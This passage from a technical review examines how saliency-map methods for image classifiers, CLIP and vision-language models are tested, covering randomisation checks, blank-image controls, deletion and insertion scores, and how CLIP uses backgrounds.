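Two other methods, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. After randomisation, the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the map values. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, which helps to explain why the outline remained. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is also zero and the digit's shape stays visible whatever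 the weights are.

### Other reasons for a map to change or stay the same

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using the weight test to rank methods. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation do badly on it, but both clearly beat gradient maps and integrated gradients on a test that covers regions with blurred patches and tracks the model's score. The paper gives two reasons for the discrepancy.

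One is that noise passes the test. Adebayo and colleagues' measures of similarity include the structural similarity index, which compares two maps *A* and *B* patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances within the patch, σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance and *C* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that produced fresh random noise each time would therefore do about as well as possible. Gradients in many deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason gradient maps do so well.

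The other reason is that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. Write the network as *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the lower part with its learned weights and *g* is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to the texture of a lawn, no choice of *g* can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map marks the lawn as irrelevant before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and randomised the rest, grass, skin and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. In ResNet-34, where skip connections carry information past each block, randomising one late layer hardly changed the map. A faithful map should hardly change in this case, because the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores.

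Transformers also have a connection around every layer, so the same caution should apply to CLIP and to generative models. But this argument weakens as the randomisation goes deeper. When all the weights were random, φ was random too, yet guided backpropagation still produced the same maps. Guided backpropagation's success in the covering test doesn't show that its maps reflect the model either. Most classifiers need edges, so covering the edges will worsen most classifiers' performance, even if the map took the edges from the image alone.

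The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that contain two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first model and the shape for the second, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph with a single object, trained and untrained networks may respond to much the same edges and so produce similar maps.

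*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats relevance propagation as a set of weighted routes from the output back to the pixels, and measures the distance between routes rather than between maps. Trained and randomised image classifiers could have clearly different routes even when their heatmaps looked alike. Some of the similarity between heatmaps therefore arises at the last step, when relevance propagation adds up all the routes that end at the same pixel.

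### How a cosine similarity of 0.963 can mean nothing

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) illustrates how much the measure of similarity matters. The model is a small vision transformer, with about 250,000 parameters, for medical images. Its map is part of the model, because each patch produces its own evidence for a class and the class score is an average of that evidence. Angelakis compared the maps before and after randomising all the weights, on four images from each of seven datasets.

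The rank correlation between the two maps' patches was negative, and their highest-valued tenths of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, so by these measures none of the original ranking survived. The cosine similarity between the maps was still 0.963, which alone would suggest that the weights hardly matter.

The cosine is high because the maps have no negative values and vary little. If two unrelated maps both have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their expected cosine similarity is about

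$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

This equals 0.963 when the standard deviation is about 20% of the mean, so two fairly flat, unrelated maps are almost identical by this measure. Rank correlation and top-patch overlap are more informative, because deletion and insertion use only the ranking and readers look mainly at the brightest regions.

### Randomisation tests on CLIP and generative models

Published randomisation tests of CLIP maps are rare. Wang and colleagues ran one for M2IB, the method that adds noise to CLIP's features. They randomised the projection layer and then worked down through the encoder, for both images and texts. The example maps changed, and they seemed to change more once the randomisation reached layer 9, where the method inserts its noise. The maps also differed between the original CLIP and a version fine-tuned on chest X-rays.

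This evidence is weak because it consists of example maps without any measure of their similarity. M2IB also uses random noise to fit a new map for each model, so two runs on the same weights might differ too. Comparing the change after randomisation with the change between two such runs would show whether randomisation has an effect beyond this noise.

Such tests seem even rarer for generative models. TAM's placebo test swaps in the map of another word, so it randomises the target but not the weights. A test that randomises the weights would need fixed-prefix scoring, because the randomised model would no longer write the original answer.

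Passing a randomisation test would prove little for some methods. CLIP's similarity maps and TAM maps are built from final states that the output never uses, but they depend on most of the model's weights, so they would probably change a great deal if those weights were randomised.

The opposite test would catch this fault. It would randomise only values that don't affect the output, such as CLIP's final patch tokens, and check that the map stays the same. The equations for the last layer show that similarity maps and TAM must fail. Grad-ECLIP and the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues would pass because they start from the gradient of the score.

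### Maps of a black canvas

Another test is to use a blank image, which contains no object for a map to find. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) gave the generative model InstructBLIP a black canvas and asked it to describe the image. They used Chefer and colleagues' method to measure how relevant each image token was to the answer. Fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than 50% of the relevance, and the pattern was similar for other meaningless images and other questions.

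Fazli and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on a few image tokens, and they call this a spatial bias. They prefer relevance to raw attention because attention in a single layer doesn't reliably show how important a token is.

The word "spatial" is doubtful here, though. InstructBLIP uses a module called a Q-Former to condense the image into 32 tokens for the language model, rather than passing it one token per patch. Each of the 32 can draw on the whole image, so fewer than 10% of them means at most three tokens, which don't correspond to particular places in the image.

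The result could come from a fault in the map or from how the model processes the image. On a black canvas, every token may contain the same information, roughly "this is black", and the model needs it from only one token. A map that highlights three tokens is correct if the model uses the information from those three, but wrong if they merely receive attention. To distinguish the two cases, one could remove these tokens, rescore the same answer, and compare the effect with that of removing three random tokens.

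Fazli and colleagues provide some evidence that the uneven attention affects the model's output. They used the attention pattern from a blank image to even out the attention on real photographs, and also raised attention to the image whenever the model was unsure of its next word. Together, these changes reduced the number of invented objects in the descriptions. But the combined result doesn't show how much the first change contributed, and changing attention can't confirm that the relevance scores were right.

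A blank image is useful as a control when reading a map. If a region is equally bright on a black canvas and on a photograph of a dog, its brightness isn't evidence about the dog, whichever explanation is correct.

### Limits of deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion test the model's behaviour directly, but on images unlike any it was trained on. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) notes that this confounds the results. A score may fall because the evidence was removed or because the altered image is unlike the training data. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal what was there, as when a map follows a dog's outline exactly and deletion leaves a dog-shaped grey patch.

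One remedy is to retrain the model on the damaged images so that they become familiar to it. Wang and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring quarter of each image with its average colour, fine-tuned CLIP on the results, and measured how much its loss on intact images rose. A larger rise means the map had covered more useful evidence. The loss rose by 10.6% for M2IB, 7.7% for Chefer and colleagues' method, 6.9% for plain gradients, 3.2% for RISE and 2.3% for Grad-CAM.

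In the test without retraining, which keeps only the highlighted regions, RISE almost tied with M2IB for first place, well ahead of plain gradients. The ranking of RISE and gradients therefore depends on the test. The test with retraining measures how much information the regions contain about the caption, rather than whether CLIP used it, because the retrained model may learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

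The choice of filler can also determine the result. For example, painting regions black removes very little from a picture of a black cat. Agarwal and colleagues avoid fillers when they compute their maps. Their method groups CLIP's patch embeddings into clusters, stops the encoder from attending to one cluster at a time, and records how far the similarity to the text falls. This leaves the pixels natural, but CLIP wasn't trained with part of its attention blocked either, so the method replaces an unfamiliar image with unfamiliar conditions inside the network.

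The size of a map's bright regions can affect its insertion and deletion scores, even when the number of pixels is the same. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 5% is about 2,500 pixels. These could form a 50 by 50 square that shows a dog's face, or scattered dots that show nothing recognisable. Insertion therefore favours maps with compact bright regions. Deletion may favour scattered ones, since holes all over the picture damage every object in it.

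Finally, a random map can score better than a real one on a single test. In Angelakis's tests, a random map had an area of 0.376 for both deletion and insertion, as the symmetry between the two tests predicts. The model's own map had 0.339 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.364 for insertion, where higher is better, so it beat the random map only on deletion. The gap between insertion and deletion is 0.025 for the model's map and zero for the random one, so the model's map contains a little information about the model.

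### Saliency-R1's comparison

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, compared several maps for generative models with deletion and insertion. Their own map adds up what each image token contributes directly to the target's logit through attention. In the notation used above for generative models, with *W<sub>OV</sub>* for the value and output matrices of a head, image token *j* contributes

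$$c_j=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\alpha_{tj}^{\ell,h}\;w_k\cdot W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\,h_j^{\ell-1}$$

to the logit of word *k*, where *t* is the position that produces the word. The map leaves out whatever reaches the word indirectly, through other tokens. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on gradients or masking may be more faithful, and chose theirs for its speed.

They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1,000 images from each dataset. The table shows results for COCO captions after deleting or inserting 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, on a scale where the blank image scores 0 and the original 100. The last column lists the overlap with object outlines (Obj-IoU) that the developers of TAM and ERCR measured on COCO with the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B.

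| Method | Deletion 5% | Deletion 15% | Deletion 30% | Insertion 5% | Insertion 15% | Insertion 30% | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 86.19 | 82.44 | 78.34 | −0.10 | 2.47 | 28.02 | 21.23 |
| Attention | 84.44 | 78.90 | 73.50 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 15.95 | 8.20 |
| Attention rollout | 84.75 | 71.57 | 58.48 | −0.11 | 0.03 | 38.43 | 5.74 |
| AttnLRP | 76.42 | 64.22 | 52.92 | −0.06 | 12.10 | 45.67 | 9.92 |
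| TAM | 83.91 | 79.33 | 73.29 | 0.02 | 23.54 | 45.24 | 27.37 |
| Saliency-R1 | 70.96 | 59.45 | 50.34 | 0.06 | 14.39 | 45.22 | – |

Grad-CAM's results were identical to CAM's to the last digit, so the two were probably the same map in this implementation.

The ranking depends on the test. TAM is far ahead on insertion at 15% of pixels, but on deletion it does about as well as raw attention. AttnLRP is second to Saliency-R1's map on deletion at every share of pixels, and slightly ahead of every other method on insertion at 30%. At 5%, the methods are indistinguishable on insertion.

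Agreement with the overlap scores changes just as much. Across the five methods that have both, the rank correlation between overlap and performance is 0.8 for insertion at 15% and −0.6 for deletion at 15%. Five methods are too few for a precise estimate, and the overlap scores come from a different model, but the pattern fits the effect of region size. TAM's smoothed maps cover objects in compact regions, which helps with overlap and early insertion. If AttnLRP and rollout produce scattered maps, they will overlap poorly with outlines but may do well on deletion simply because they remove parts from all over the image. Without a random ranking for comparison, we can't tell how much of their success comes from scatter.

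On OpenPSG, a second dataset, every method scored below zero when only 5% of the pixels were visible, and AttnLRP scored −11.77. These negative scores mean that the model assigned its own answer a lower probability when shown a few fragments of the right image than when shown no image, which shows how strange the partial images are as inputs.

### When faithfulness and plausibility scores disagree

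The tests don't always conflict. Across the eight CLIP methods that Zhao and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the rank correlation between mask overlap and the gap between insertion and deletion scores is 0.90. ImageNet photographs usually show one object, and CLIP's score for that object's name usually depends on the object itself, so a map that highlights the object tends to do well on both measures. The two rankings differ mostly near the top, where CLIP Surgery has the better overlap and Grad-ECLIP has the larger gap.

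A small change to one method can also move the two scores in opposite directions. When Zhao and colleagues removed Grad-ECLIP's spatial weights, its mask overlap rose from 28.69% to 33.14%, while the gap between insertion and deletion shrank. Someone tuning the method for overlap would have kept the less faithful version. Zhao and colleagues say that localisation doesn't necessarily indicate faithfulness.

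Cedro and Chlebus also found that overlap and dependence on learned weights don't always increase together. They tested five mapping methods on eleven image classifiers, using pet pictures and chest X-rays with outlined regions. Pre-training usually made the classifiers more accurate and their maps more dependent on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently improve the maps' overlap with the outlined regions. Some classifiers were accurate even though their maps had almost no overlap with these regions.

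More generally, Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

Saliency-R1 trains the model to produce plausible maps by rewarding it for the share of its map that falls inside a box drawn by people. On test images, this share rose from 19.26% to 30.08% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the brightest point fell inside the box 38.63% of the time, up from 24.49%. Gong and colleagues treat a high share as a sign of faithful reasoning.

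After such training, however, overlap is no longer independent evidence, because the model has learned to increase it. The reward also depends only on direct contributions, so the model could raise these inside the box while still getting information indirectly from elsewhere. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher than after training without this reward, which suggests that the training changed how the model uses images. Testing the model with the boxed regions deleted, both before and after training, would show whether its answers now depend more on them.

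### Whether CLIP really uses the background

The inverted similarity maps that Li and colleagues found could be faithful if CLIP relied on the background. Checking this requires evidence other than the maps.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether CLIP depends on backgrounds without using a saliency map. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image editor to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, from beaches to kitchens. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points. It hardly fell for some categories, but fell by more than 50 points for others. This suggests that CLIP depends on the background for many categories, though it isn't conclusive, because the image editor may have altered some of the objects too.

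The same paper's map-based analysis suggests that CLIP relies much less on the background. It computes a map for the label CLIP chose and counts an error as background-driven if the map overlaps more with the background than with the object. By this count, 9.1% of ImageNet errors are background-driven, as cited in the introduction, and so are 15.6% of errors on the edited images.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the fall in accuracy. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points to 52.2% on the edited images, so its error rate roughly doubled, from about 24% to 48%. About half of the errors on the edited images therefore appeared with the new backgrounds, yet the maps attribute fewer than one in six errors to the background.

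One likely reason is that the count leaves out errors caused by losing *helpful* context. Suppose CLIP recognises a water ouzel partly by the stream. If the editor moves the bird to a kitchen, CLIP may mistake it for a similar bird. The map for the wrong label then highlights the bird, so the analysis counts the error as a confusion between similar categories, even though the missing stream caused it.

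The same objection applies to the paper's analysis of CounterAnimals, a dataset of animals against common (easy) and unusual (hard) backgrounds. CLIP's error rate was 32.1% on the easy images and 46.6% on the hard ones, while the share of background-driven errors was about the same (6.23% and 7.26%). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that backgrounds explain little of the difference. But if CLIP fails on hard images because they lack the usual context, those errors wouldn't count as background-driven.

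CLIP therefore probably uses backgrounds more than the 9.1% suggests. But this doesn't make the inverted similarity maps accurate, because the patch contributions that affect the score favour the object on average. CLIP can use context and also produce inverted similarity maps without one causing the other.

The edited images could directly test whether inverted similarity maps reflect CLIP's use of the background. If they do, the maps should be most inverted for the categories whose accuracy fell most, and hardly inverted for those whose accuracy didn't fall. For a single photograph, one can replace the background and keep the object, then replace the object and keep the background, and compare the two changes in CLIP's score.

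### Which test detects which failure

| Test | Failure it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The map doesn't depend on what the model learned | Noise passes, and a faithful map may rightly stay similar when only some layers are random |
| Shuffle the training labels | The map doesn't depend on the learned link between images and labels | Requires training a new model, which is impractical for large ones |
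| Randomise values the output doesn't depend on | The map is built from unused values | Says nothing about whether the rest of the map is right |
| Change the text or target word | The map is the same for every text or word | A map that merely locates the named object also passes |
| Use a blank image | The same tokens are bright whatever the image contains | Can't separate a fault in the map from a habit of the model |
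| Deletion and insertion, with random rankings as a control | The ranking misses regions that affect the score | Depends on the filler, the size of the regions and the model's reaction to unnatural images |
| Remove regions and retrain | The highlighted regions contain little useful information | Tests the retrained model instead of the original |
| Overlap with outlines | The map fails to locate the object | Counts real use of context as an error |
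| Replace the background | The map hides the model's use of context, or shows use that doesn't exist | Editing may also change the object |
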